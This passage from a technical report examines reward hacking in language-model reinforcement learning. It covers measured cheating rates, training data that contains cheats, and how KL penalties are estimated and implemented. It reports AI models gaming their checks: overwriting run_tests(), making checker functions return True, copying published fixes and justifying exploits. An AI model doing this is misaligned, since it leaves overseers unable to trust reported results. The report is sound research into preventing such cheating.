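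A smaller α is safer but makes the imitator ask the human expert more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time, so the probability falls toward zero, though perhaps slowly. If it fell as 1 divided by the square root of the number of steps, it would satisfy the theorem, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. In their simulation, an imitator with 531,441 hypotheses learned to recommend restaurants to three clients, who would leave if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the expert about 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs.

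An agent that uses this reference must also be allowed not to act, because in some situations every action may have a lowest value of zero. Cohen and colleagues suggest having a person take over when the agent's budget doesn't allow it to act, and giving interrupted runs a score of zero to encourage the agent to act whenever its budget allows.

### Why nobody can build it yet

The imitator has to track a huge number of hypotheses and compare their predictions at every step. A language model is a single network trained to give one set of probabilities, and there is no known way to extract the range of things that people might do from it. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained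 on much the same text could easily all make the same overestimate.

The number of questions the imitator needs to ask is also in dispute. Michael Cohen presented the method in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility that some hypotheses predict people perfectly until a crucial moment and then predict something catastrophic. If each one fails at a different moment, the imitator may need a separate question to eliminate each. Christiano thought the honest hypothesis could easily take 100 more bits to describe than an effective treacherous one. About 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) treacherous hypotheses could then outrank it, which would make the method unworkable.

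Cohen accepted that the worst case was at least that bad but thought it implausible. He expected most wrong hypotheses to fail early and in large groups, and he expected the treacherous ones to be longer because they have to compute both what people would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, for example if it generates that part by running something simpler. He also expected efficient learning systems to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so running many would multiply the computation for every prediction. Neither had a way to measure the lengths of these hypotheses.

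*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that already runs on real models. It combines several models into a sampler that either produces an output or abstains. The sampler's risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the group, and developers don't need to know which models those are. Averaging the models doesn't give this protection. If two models use an exploit once in a million runs and a third uses it in 30% of runs, the average rate is 10%, while the median is one in a million. The method works only if the safe models' outputs overlap enough, and it can't correct an error that all the models share. Kalai and colleagues tested it on artificial distributions and on image generation. It filters the models' outputs and doesn't supply a reference for reinforcement learning.

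Even a perfect cautious imitator would limit what an agent can achieve. Another reader who replied to Cohen and colleagues objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people couldn't do themselves. A third thought that rewards can take an agent further than examples of behaviour can, since people can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this, and claim only that their approach could lead to performance that is "decently superhuman" and not catastrophic. The coding agent would have to stop and ask before making a brilliant repair that no person would write, just as it would before using an exploit.

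## How much cheating has the reference model learned from its training data?

Measured cheating rates range from about 1 in 5,000 runs, for a lightly trained Claude model that could overwrite its tests, to three in four, for GPT-5 on coding tasks that no honest program can pass. The rate depends on the task, the wording of the prompt and the training data. Real training data includes accounts and examples of cheating, as well as transcripts from other models that cheated, whereas the previous section assumed that the reference imitates people who never cheat. In one experiment, about 190 transcripts from models that cheated, out of 15,599 in total, were enough for reinforcement learning to make the model cheat habitually.

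### Knowledge, ability and habit

A reference model can know that an exploit exists, and even be able to carry it out, without using it unprompted. Only unprompted use determines q, the reference model's probability of the exploit, because the agent's prompts don't ask for cheating. For example, a model could explain how to overwrite run_tests() and do it correctly on request, yet have a tiny q because it almost never does so when a user asks it to fix the date code.

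EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures both how well models can find exploits and how often they use them without being told to. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checking program. They fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the kinds and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt told the models to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, open-weight models from Alibaba and OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were roughly equally able to find exploits, but an agent that always cheated would have a KL divergence of at least 1.4 nats from GPT-OSS and at least 3.0 nats from Qwen.

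Knowledge and ability still affect q indirectly. An agent can write the missing instruction itself, for instance a note to check the tests for weaknesses, and the reference may then continue much as if a user had given that instruction. If the reference succeeded 35% of the time from that point, the rest of the exploit would add only about 1 nat. In principle q already includes this route, but a developer who estimates q from a few hundred runs could easily miss it.

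### Cheating examples in supervised data

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model on worked solutions from a stronger model. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a few of those solutions are cheats. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, the other with the function that checks the answer, and returns edited versions of both. It can fill in a correct expression, or cheat by changing the target or making the checking function always return True. The reward depends only on whether the check passes, but the researchers can also calculate exactly whether the answer is right.

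The training data consists of 15,599 attempts by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that passed the check, out of about 16,000 collected. About 1.2% of the 15,599 were cheats, which o4-mini sometimes used when it couldn't find a solution. If the total was exactly 16,000, o4-mini failed to solve the puzzle in about 590 attempts and cheated successfully in about a third of them. The other two-thirds failed the check and were discarded, so where o4-mini couldn't solve the puzzle, the training data contains only cheats. The 1.2% average therefore probably understates how often a model trained on this data would cheat on the hardest puzzles.

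Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then took the models that hadn't, trained them on o4-mini's transcripts and repeated the reinforcement learning. All of them started with a cheating rate near zero. Within a few hundred steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were cheating in 80% to 90% of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training may explain why the results varied, but they didn't test this.

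They also removed every cheat from the transcripts and repeated the same training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. Because they changed only the cheats in the supervised data, this is good evidence that those cheats caused the later cheating, at least in this model.

The data also affected how the models cheated. After training on o4-mini's transcripts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checking function in almost every cheat. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead.

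Another experiment varied the share of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 transcripts. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B settled at a cheating rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached roughly 45% to 52%. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% at every share, but got there faster when the share was higher. Since Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% with no supervised stage, the 1,900 honest transcripts in the 5% set may have reduced its cheating.

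Khalifa and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their training settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the cheating. But a starting rate "near zero" is weak reassurance, because a reference that cheats in 0.1% of runs would usually not cheat at all in a few hundred test attempts. That rate was enough for near-constant cheating on the earlier impossible task.

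### Documents that only describe cheating

Training text can raise q without containing any examples of cheating. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) describes preliminary experiments at Anthropic that used two generated sets of fictional documents about Claude, the company's model. One set claimed that Claude never hacks its reward, and the other that it always does when it gets the chance. Both discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it.

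The researchers continued training pretrained models on one of the two sets of documents, then gave them tasks that invited shortcuts, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone. The largest model took the shortcut in 4.7% of responses before this training, 9.1% after the documents in favour of hacking, and 3.5% after the documents against it. For Haiku, another Claude model, the figures were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. However, one of the other models didn't cheat more after the documents in favour of hacking, and another didn't cheat less after the documents against it.

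They also tested an exploit almost identical to the one in our running example. The model solved simple Python problems and could see the grading code, including comments about a weakness that let a submission overwrite the test function. For this test, Haiku had also gone through a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. It tried to overwrite the function in 0.02% of cases, compared with 0.09% after training on documents in favour of hacking and 0.01% after training on documents against it. Only the model trained on documents in favour succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

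These changes are modest in KL terms. The documents in favour of hacking lowered the divergence of an agent that always attempts the overwrite from 8.5 to 7.0 nats, which reduces the penalty from 0.85 to 0.70 points at a β of 0.1. A one-point exploit would outweigh the penalty in both cases.

More realistic supervised or reinforcement learning afterwards brought the overwriting back to zero or close to it, but some milder effects survived. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues put models that showed almost no reasoning about rewards after supervised training in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those trained on the documents in favour of hacking reasoned about their reward far more often. A low cheating rate after supervised training therefore doesn't prove that earlier influences have gone. The study used about 92 million and 150 million tokens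 of documents, all at the end of pretraining, so it probably exaggerates the effect of the scattered discussions of reward hacking in ordinary training text.

### Correcting the data before reinforcement learning

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open-weight models, also describes an agent that tended to reward hack in early experiments. When asked to repair a bug in an open-source project, the agent often looked up the published fix by installing a newer release and reading the source code, downloading the corrected file, or searching the project's discussions for the original solution.

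Programmers do all of these things every day, and it usually isn't cheating. A reference trained on human-written text about programming is therefore likely to assign them fairly high probability, even if nobody who wrote that text ever cheated. The commands for installing a package are the same whether the agent wants to use the package or copy a fix from it, so a KL penalty has little basis for discouraging one more than the other.

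Xiaomi's developers turned the early cases into training examples and added them during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In each example, the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises the step where it went wrong and continues with actions that fit the task. The original mistake is still recognisable in the revised text. Examples like these should make the reference less likely to carry out a cheat it has thought of, even if it still thinks of the cheat. That would lower q in the earlier breakdown of an exploit's KL.

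Xiaomi reports that the corrected examples improved the model's alignment but gives no figure for their effect. It also removed leaked solutions from the training environments, blocked network access, sent an agent to search for remaining exploits and gave zero reward to runs with confirmed cheating, so the effect of the examples cannot be separated from that of the other measures. The published training objective contains no KL term, so the report does not show how a KL penalty would have worked with the examples.

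### Measured rates before further training

EleutherAI's reinforcement learning experiments suggest that q can be very low. The researchers wanted to see reward hacking emerge, mainly in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts allowed. The models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty checker's score and the secure checker's grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that gap were honest but incorrect programs that the weak tests had missed.

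This shows that the exploits were hard for these models to learn, not that a loophole is safe. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, also started near zero but soon learned to overwrite its tests. One possible reason for the difference is that the EleutherAI problems spread the reward across many kinds of exploit, so practising one helped little with another.

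*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 tool-using models took shortcuts on multi-step tasks that they could have solved honestly. The shortcuts included reading the grader's hidden files, inventing intermediate results and changing the evaluation code. DeepSeek-V3, which had mostly supervised training after pretraining, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went directly from the same pretrained model to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available, the rates rose to 3.9% and 22.3%.

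Each model attempted only 40 six-step tasks, so V3's 0.6% corresponds to one or two exploits. Thaman acknowledges that the models also differ in ways other than whether they had reinforcement learning. Still, the gap between their exploit rates is large enough to be more credible than either rate alone.

Impossible tasks give a cleaner measure, because a model can pass them only by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. When they altered a single expected result, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real software projects but only 2.9% of those based on short programming puzzles. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, possibly because a model needs to understand a project before it can cheat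 on it. This is another way ability affects q.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested GPT-OSS 20B on the puzzle version and found a cheating rate of 3%, which rose to 38% after the model was trained in coding environments with loopholes. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning on GPT-5 and GPT-OSS before releasing them, so we can't infer from these rates what a purely pretrained or supervised model would do on an impossible task.

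The table converts several of these rates into the minimum KL divergence for an agent that always cheats. The last column applies the break-even rule to a cheat that gains 1 point.

| Model and task | Source | Cheating rate | KL if the agent always cheats (nats) | Break-even β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, solvable Python problems | Hu and colleagues | 0.02% (attempts) | 8.5 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3, solvable tool tasks | Thaman | 0.6% | 5.1 | 0.20 |
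| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solvable Python problems | Khalifa and colleagues | 3% (of passing answers) | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, impossible puzzles | Khursheed and colleagues | 3% | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solvable tool tasks | Thaman | 13.9% | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, impossible software tasks | Zhong and colleagues | 76% | 0.3 | 3.6 |

These rates come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. Khalifa and colleagues used another language model to identify cheats, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on only 75% of this model's answers. An average also hides differences between tasks, and an agent will cheat most on the tasks where the reference cheats most.

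A cheating rate low enough to protect an agent is also hard to verify. At a β of 0.1, the break-even rate for a one-point exploit is 1 run in 22,026. To be 95% confident that a reference cheats less often than that, developers would need about 66,000 runs without any cheating. By comparison, *ImpossibleBench* contains 103 puzzles and 349 software tasks, each in two versions.

The prompt can affect the cheating rate as much as the choice of model does. On impossible puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. If GPT-5 were the reference, always cheating would require a KL divergence of 0.08 nats under the loosest prompt and 4.6 nats under the strictest. On the software tasks, a stricter prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.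 Letting the model end the run by reporting a faulty task reduced it further to 9%.

### Choosing the reference

A developer can penalise drift from the pretrained model, from a supervised version of it, or from a version that has already had some reinforcement learning. The choice affects both q and the reference's chance of solving the task honestly. The best penalised policy keeps the reference's ratio of honest to cheating solutions that earn the same reward, so a low cheating rate in the reference isn't enough if its honest solutions are even rarer.

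A purely pretrained model hasn't learned cheats from a faulty reward or from another model's transcripts, unless such transcripts were in its pretraining text. But it is usually a poor agent, so a penalty for diverging from it would discourage the trained agent from learning to use tools and follow instructions. Developers might then have to lower β so far that the penalty no longer deterred cheating.

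Supervised training makes honest solutions more likely, but the model also learns any cheats in the data. A filter that keeps every passing transcript, like the one Khalifa and colleagues used, can increase the share of cheats because it removes honest failures and keeps successful cheats. They recommend checking the data against the true answer once, before training starts. That was easy for arithmetic puzzles. Most software projects have no exact check, but developers can at least discard transcripts in which the model edited the tests.

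The reference may also include the effects of an earlier training stage that developers no longer think about. In one experiment, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained base models on synthetic documents, then on ordinary instructions, and then by reinforcement learning on coding problems, with a penalty on KL divergence from the model as it stood just before the reinforcement learning. Any tendency that the documents created and the instruction training left in place was therefore part of the reference and added nothing to the penalty.

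A model that has already had reinforcement learning is the riskiest reference if its rewards had loopholes. The GPT-OSS model that Khursheed and colleagues trained has a cheating rate of 38% on the impossible puzzles, up from 3%. Using it as the reference for another round of training would raise the β needed to make a one-point cheat unprofitable from 0.29 to about 1.03. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would be a worse reference than V3 for the same reason, since its runs included one exploit for every six successes, compared with one for every 130 in V3's.

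A penalty for diverging from such a model can even preserve cheating after the developers have fixed the reward. Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 85% of attempts when it sampled normally. Suppose developers now make it the reference and reward only honest solutions, and generously assume that it solves the puzzle honestly in the other 15% of attempts.

| β | Best policy cheats, if the reference cheats in 85% of attempts | Best policy cheats, if the reference cheats in 1% |
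|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.00005% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 68% | 0.4% |

With a β of 1, the agent still cheats in about two-thirds of its attempts although cheating earns no reward, because stopping would move it too far from the reference. A strong penalty preserves the reference's behaviour equally well whether the reference is honest or cheats.

### The norm against cheating

A reference model also learns from human text that cheating is wrong. Programmers complain about colleagues who delete failing tests, and teachers explain why copied answers don't count. A reference trained on this writing might rarely cheat, and staying close to it would then help keep the agent honest. Some evidence supports this. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone stayed honest despite an obvious loophole. Haiku almost never tried to overwrite its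 tests, even though comments in the grading code pointed out the weakness. GPT-5 nearly stopped cheating on the impossible puzzles when the instructions clearly stated what to do instead.

However, a norm against cheating adds much to the penalty only if it makes cheating much rarer. The documents claiming that Claude never hacks its reward cut the largest model's rate of shortcuts by a quarter, which adds 0.3 nats. They halved the attempts to overwrite tests, which adds 0.7 nats, or 0.07 points at a β of 0.1. Making an exploit ten times rarer would add 2.3 nats.

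Teaching the norm directly may not be enough either. Khursheed and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow a short set of rules, including never gaming an evaluation. They used documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the rules. On impossible software tasks, the resulting models cheated about as often as the original. After further training in coding environments with loopholes, they still learned to cheat on impossible coding tasks, even when that training also rewarded following the rules. The rules did have some lasting effect. On written tasks unlike the coding environments, these models cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same loophole training. Every coding environment had a loophole, which is harsher than ordinary training.

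A model can also keep a norm but argue that it doesn't apply. In another part of that study, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Among the models that had learned the rules, 92% of harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. Thaman found a similar pattern in models given no special training. Where models showed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of exploits, usually by saying that the shortcut was efficient or that time was short.

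Justifications like these are common in human writing, so a reference model may assign them fairly high probability, which would lower the KL of the whole route to the exploit. None of these studies measured the size of this effect.

The norm may have a further drawback. Models that learn to cheat in training sometimes misbehave in other ways too. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes a hypothesis from Anthropic researchers that this happens because pretraining has taught the model to associate reward hacking with misaligned behaviour in general, so that learning one brings out the other. Describing the hacking as acceptable in the training prompt reduced the wider misbehaviour, which fits the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a reference that has absorbed the norm makes the agent less likely to start cheating, but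 makes the consequences worse if it learns to cheat anyway.

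## Do real training runs enforce the limit, and does it last into deployment?

Real training runs rarely enforce the limit that the theorems assume, and no limit carries over into deployment, where an agent normally runs without its reference policy. A KL penalty discourages drift from that policy but doesn't cap it. One popular implementation penalizes a different quantity, which barely depends on how rare an exploit is. Many recent recipes for training reasoning models and agents leave the penalty out.

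### A penalty without a ceiling

The event bound applies only to an agent whose total KL stays below a known number. With a fixed β, nobody knows that number in advance, because the agent drifts as far as the reward makes worthwhile. Developers find out how far by measuring the KL.

Ziegler and colleagues came closer to a cap by adjusting β during training to keep the KL near a target. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models after pretraining, each adjustment changed β by a tenth of the percentage gap between the KL and its target, with the gap limited to 20% in either direction. β could therefore change by at most 2% per adjustment, and doubling it took about 35 adjustments. An agent that suddenly found a high-reward exploit could stay above the target for some time.

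Lambert reports that developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or no KL term. A rewrite of TRL, a widely used training library, removed its β controller. Open Instruct, another library, uses a fixed β of 0.05. At that setting, by the break-even rule, an exploit that adds one point of reward outweighs its KL penalty unless the reference uses it in fewer than 1 run in 485 million.

### Two estimates of the same number

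Training programs estimate KL from the tokens the model samples, and two estimates are common. K1 is ln(π/ρ), the log ratio used so far in this report. K3 is K1 plus ρ/π − 1. The added term averages zero over the trained model's own samples, so both estimates are correct on average.

Here are both for the coding agent at the point where it chose between three next tokens:

| The token opens | Reference ρ | Trained π | K1 | K3 |
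|---|---|---|---|---|
| a correction of the date code | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 | 0.06 |
| a look at another file | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| a rewrite of run_tests() | 0.01 | 0.25 | 3.22 | 2.26 |
| Average over the trained model's choices | | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

K3 is never negative, and here it varies less from sample to sample than K1, with a standard deviation of 0.96 against 1.51. Many developers prefer it for that reason.

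### Reward or loss

Training requires the gradient of the KL as well as its size. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise the KL fastest, so moving the weights the opposite way lowers it. Programs compute the gradient in two ways.

A program can put the KL estimate in the reward, as in the penalised objective described earlier, and the learning algorithm then makes low-scoring answers less likely. Alternatively, it can put the estimate in the loss, the function that the software differentiates to update the weights. The software then calculates how the estimate would change with the weights while holding the sampled text fixed, so it can't account for how different weights would also produce different text.

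Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the second method generally gives the wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* works through all four combinations and tests them on language models:

| Estimate and placement | What the update lowers, on average | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π, ρ) of the whole run | Stable |
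| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π, ρ) of the whole run, but it also raises KL(ρ, π) at each token | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | KL(ρ, π) at each token | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no KL penalty on average, because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, so increases in some cancel decreases in others.

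Using the K3 estimator of KL in the reward can penalize an agent for behaving like its reference. Suppose the reference looks at other files in 29% of cases, but the agent now does so in only 0.1%. When the agent does look, the K1 penalty is −5.7, which encourages looking, while the K3 penalty is 283, which strongly discourages it.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) popularised putting K3 in the loss. The algorithm scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. Tang and Munos point out that the effect of K3 in the loss is accidental, because all of it comes from the term ρ/π − 1, which was only included to reduce noise.

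### The reversed penalty and rare exploits

KL(ρ, π) averages over what the reference does, so an action that the reference almost never takes hardly affects it. Tang and Munos give the best policy under a penalty of this kind:

π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (λ − r(y))

Here λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier impossible task, the reference cheats in 0.1% of runs. If we treat the exploit as a single choice and set β to 0.2, the best policy cheats in 13% of runs under KL(π, ρ) and 80% under KL(ρ, π).

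This penalty doesn't prevent cheating even when the reference rarely cheats. As the reference's cheating rate q falls towards zero, the best policy's cheating rate approaches 1 − β, for any β below 1. With a β of 0.2, the agent would cheat in about 80% of runs even if the reference did so once in a billion. The protection described in earlier sections comes from a log(1/q) term, which this penalty lacks. In practice, the agent may still never use a very rare exploit, because training can reinforce only the behaviour it samples.

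### Early tokens and later divergence

GRPO's penalty also differs from the KL of a whole run because it treats every token separately. An early token can lead the agent into a situation where its later choices diverge sharply from the reference's. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that with whole-run KL, the update to each token depends on the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end, while with token-level KL it depends only on the token's own log ratio. Tang and Munos therefore call the token-level version a partial gradient at best, even when implemented correctly.

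The difference can decide whether training favors an exploit. The coding agent from earlier opens the file with run_tests() (10% probability under the reference), writes that the quickest fix is to make the function report success (0.2%), begins the edit (53%), and writes the replacement (95%). These probabilities multiply to 1 in 10,000. Suppose β is 0.15 and only the exploit earns the point.

When the KL is computed over the whole run, opening the file leads to a total of 9.21 nats, or a penalty of 1.38 points, which is more than the one point at stake. Under the token-level version, the penalty for opening the file covers only that step's 2.30 nats, or 0.35 points, and the penalty for the announcement is 0.93 points. Each step's own penalty is smaller than the point it leads to, so training reinforces every step.

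The table shows how often the agent cheats once training has settled, if each of the four choices can adjust independently. In the last column, the announcement is 1,000 times less likely under the reference policy.

| What the penalty lowers | Reference cheats in 1 run in 10,000 | Reference cheats in 1 run in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π, ρ) of the whole run (K1 in the reward) | 7% | 0.008% |
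| KL(π, ρ) at each token | 53% | 0.016% |
| KL(ρ, π) at each token (K3 in the loss) | 65% | 65% |

These calculations are for a simplified agent, whereas a real network adjusts its choices together. Still, they show that two training runs with the same β and reference can end up with very different amounts of cheating, depending on a setting that looks like a technical detail.

### Stability and accuracy in the experiments

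Tang and Munos tested the variants on language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with a β of 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards at similar KL. The model stayed close to its reference, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. The results differed when they trained the small model to reproduce the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter model, whose outputs started far from its own. K3 in the loss barely reduced the intended KL, while the correct token-level version reduced it and the whole-sequence version reduced it faster.

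The choice probably matters for exploits even in ordinary training, where the KL is usually low. Most of an exploit's KL falls on a few tokens, and on those tokens the agent is far from its reference even if the average is low.

*A Comedy of Estimators* compared the variants by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with β between 0.05 and 1. K1 in the loss made Llama's training unstable at three of the four settings. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse in both models at every setting. The other two combinations were stable, and K1 in the reward gave more accurate models than K3 in the loss. With a β of 0.05, Qwen's relative gain in accuracy was about 6% on maths tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it hadn't trained on. Llama's gains were about 16% and 4%. Raising β lowered accuracy.

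The penalty was more useful when the researchers trained asynchronously, as many large projects do to save time. In asynchronous training, the text in each update comes from a version of the model that is several updates old. On a number puzzle with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates, training was unstable without a KL term. A β of only 0.005 stabilized it, as long as the program used one of the two stable combinations.

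The paper recommends K1 in the reward as the default and lists the settings that select it in three popular libraries. Its experiments measured accuracy and stability, not cheating. The calculations above suggest that this version should also resist rare exploits better, but none of these studies tested that.

### Which recipes still use the penalty?

Lambert writes in his textbook that most implementations include a KL penalty, but says in his lecture that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for agents. Both can be true if the software offers the penalty and the people who train agents set its coefficient, β, to zero. The published recipes mostly fit this explanation.

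Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two families of open models, were trained without the KL penalty. They give the usual reasons for omitting it, that it slows training and may not improve the result, but warn that doing so risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or from another language model acting as judge.

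*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on GLM-4.5's successor, removes the KL term from the reasoning stage of reinforcement learning "to accelerate RL improvement". The β still in its formula, set to 2, is a cutoff rather than a KL weight. Training ignores tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model.

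According to Lambert, Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models from K2 to K3 without a KL penalty or a reference policy. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, derives the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but its own training uses a "zero-KL" objective, to which the formula doesn't apply. Xiaomi's published objective for MiMo-V2.6 has no KL term either.

One exception is *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which aims to stop agents from misusing tools and defines agent training as maximising reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model.

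Without the penalty, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the objective depends only on the expected reward and not on the original model. This can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that training doesn't reward. GLM-5's developers faced a version of this problem, since each stage of training could erode skills from the stage before. They added a final stage in which the finished models from earlier stages act as teachers. The model writes answers, and each token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's own. This is K1 with its sign reversed, so the stage amounts to a token-level KL penalty with no task reward. The teachers serve as a reference, but some of them were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. If a teacher had learned an exploit, this stage would tend to restore it along with the skills.

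### Does training stay close to the reference anyway?

Lambert argues that reinforcement learning limits drift even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own outputs. He cites research in which such training tends to find, of the many high-reward solutions, those with a low KL from the starting model. In a public run with no KL penalty (β = 0), an OLMo-2-7B model's reward climbed over about a million attempts, while its KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated. He describes this as a healthy curve.

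This tendency would limit cheating wherever the honest solution is closer to the starting model than the exploit is. On an impossible task, only the exploit earns high reward, so the nearest high-reward policy is one that uses it.

He also argues that verifiable rewards, such as a check against a known answer, are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. That holds for an answer key the model can't touch, but not for run_tests(), a verifiable reward that the agent can edit. Most of the cheating measured in the previous section was against rewards of this kind.

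### Drift from the sampler

Agent developers have shifted their attention to a different kind of drift, between the model that generates the runs and the model that training updates. The two should be identical, but asynchronous training leaves the generating model a few updates behind, and the two run on different software that rounds numbers differently. These small differences add up over a long run with many tool calls. Lambert says drift from the generating model, which he calls the sampler, has replaced drift from the starting point as the failure that limits agent training.

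Lambert's evidence comes from *Tmax* (2026), a project he helped write up that trained agents to carry out tasks in a terminal. He reports that instability grew in runs with more than ten agent turns and was absent in runs with fewer than five. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. Training often collapsed after 300 steps. The team improved stability by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, comparing more attempts per task, and repairing the infrastructure that ran the agents' commands.

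Instead of the penalty, *Tmax* uses DPPO, which leaves a token out of the update if the sampler and the model in training give it probabilities that differ too much. DPPO's measure of the difference approximates total variation distance, so it barely changes when the probability of the token that begins an exploit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Limits of this kind also move with the model as it trains. GLM-5's training, for example, stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has risen by 28% since the answers were sampled. If one token decides whether the agent cheats, and each round raises its probability by 28%, 38 rounds are enough to take it from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty. For comparison, the training run in *Tmax* lasted 500 steps.

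*Tmax* dealt with loopholes by repairing the tasks. A language model had generated all of them, and a review found that 10.9% leaked the answer in the files the agent started with. Another model then repaired the faulty ones. Qwen 3.5 9B solved 65.6% of tasks on one benchmark after training on the repaired set, compared with 59.8% after training on the original set. According to the paper, the repair probably worked by making the model less likely to rely on shortcuts.

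The recipe also skips any group of 32 attempts at a task that all get the same score, since there is no difference between them to learn from. In about 40% of groups, every attempt failed. Skipping these groups saves computation, but on impossible tasks it leaves the groups that contain cheating. If the agent cheats in 1 of 1,000 attempts at such a task, about 3% of groups contain a cheat. The program drops the other 97% and trains on the groups where a cheat was probably the only success. With β at zero, the objective has no term that penalizes the cheat.

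### One prompt in a thousand

Even if a developer uses the penalty and codes it correctly, a low measured KL can hide rare departures from the reference because it is an average over training prompts. An average over runs can hide them in the same way. An agent that always uses our 9.21-nat exploit on 1 prompt in 1,000, and otherwise behaves like its reference, adds only about 0.009 nats to the average.

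This averaging doesn't weaken the penalty itself, because the exploit's reward also arises on only one prompt in 1,000, and the gain and penalty on that prompt stay the same. Averaging does weaken anything that acts on the mean KL, such as a target that β is adjusted to meet or a cap on the measured KL. An average of 0.1 nats would let the agent use this exploit every time on about 1 prompt in 92.

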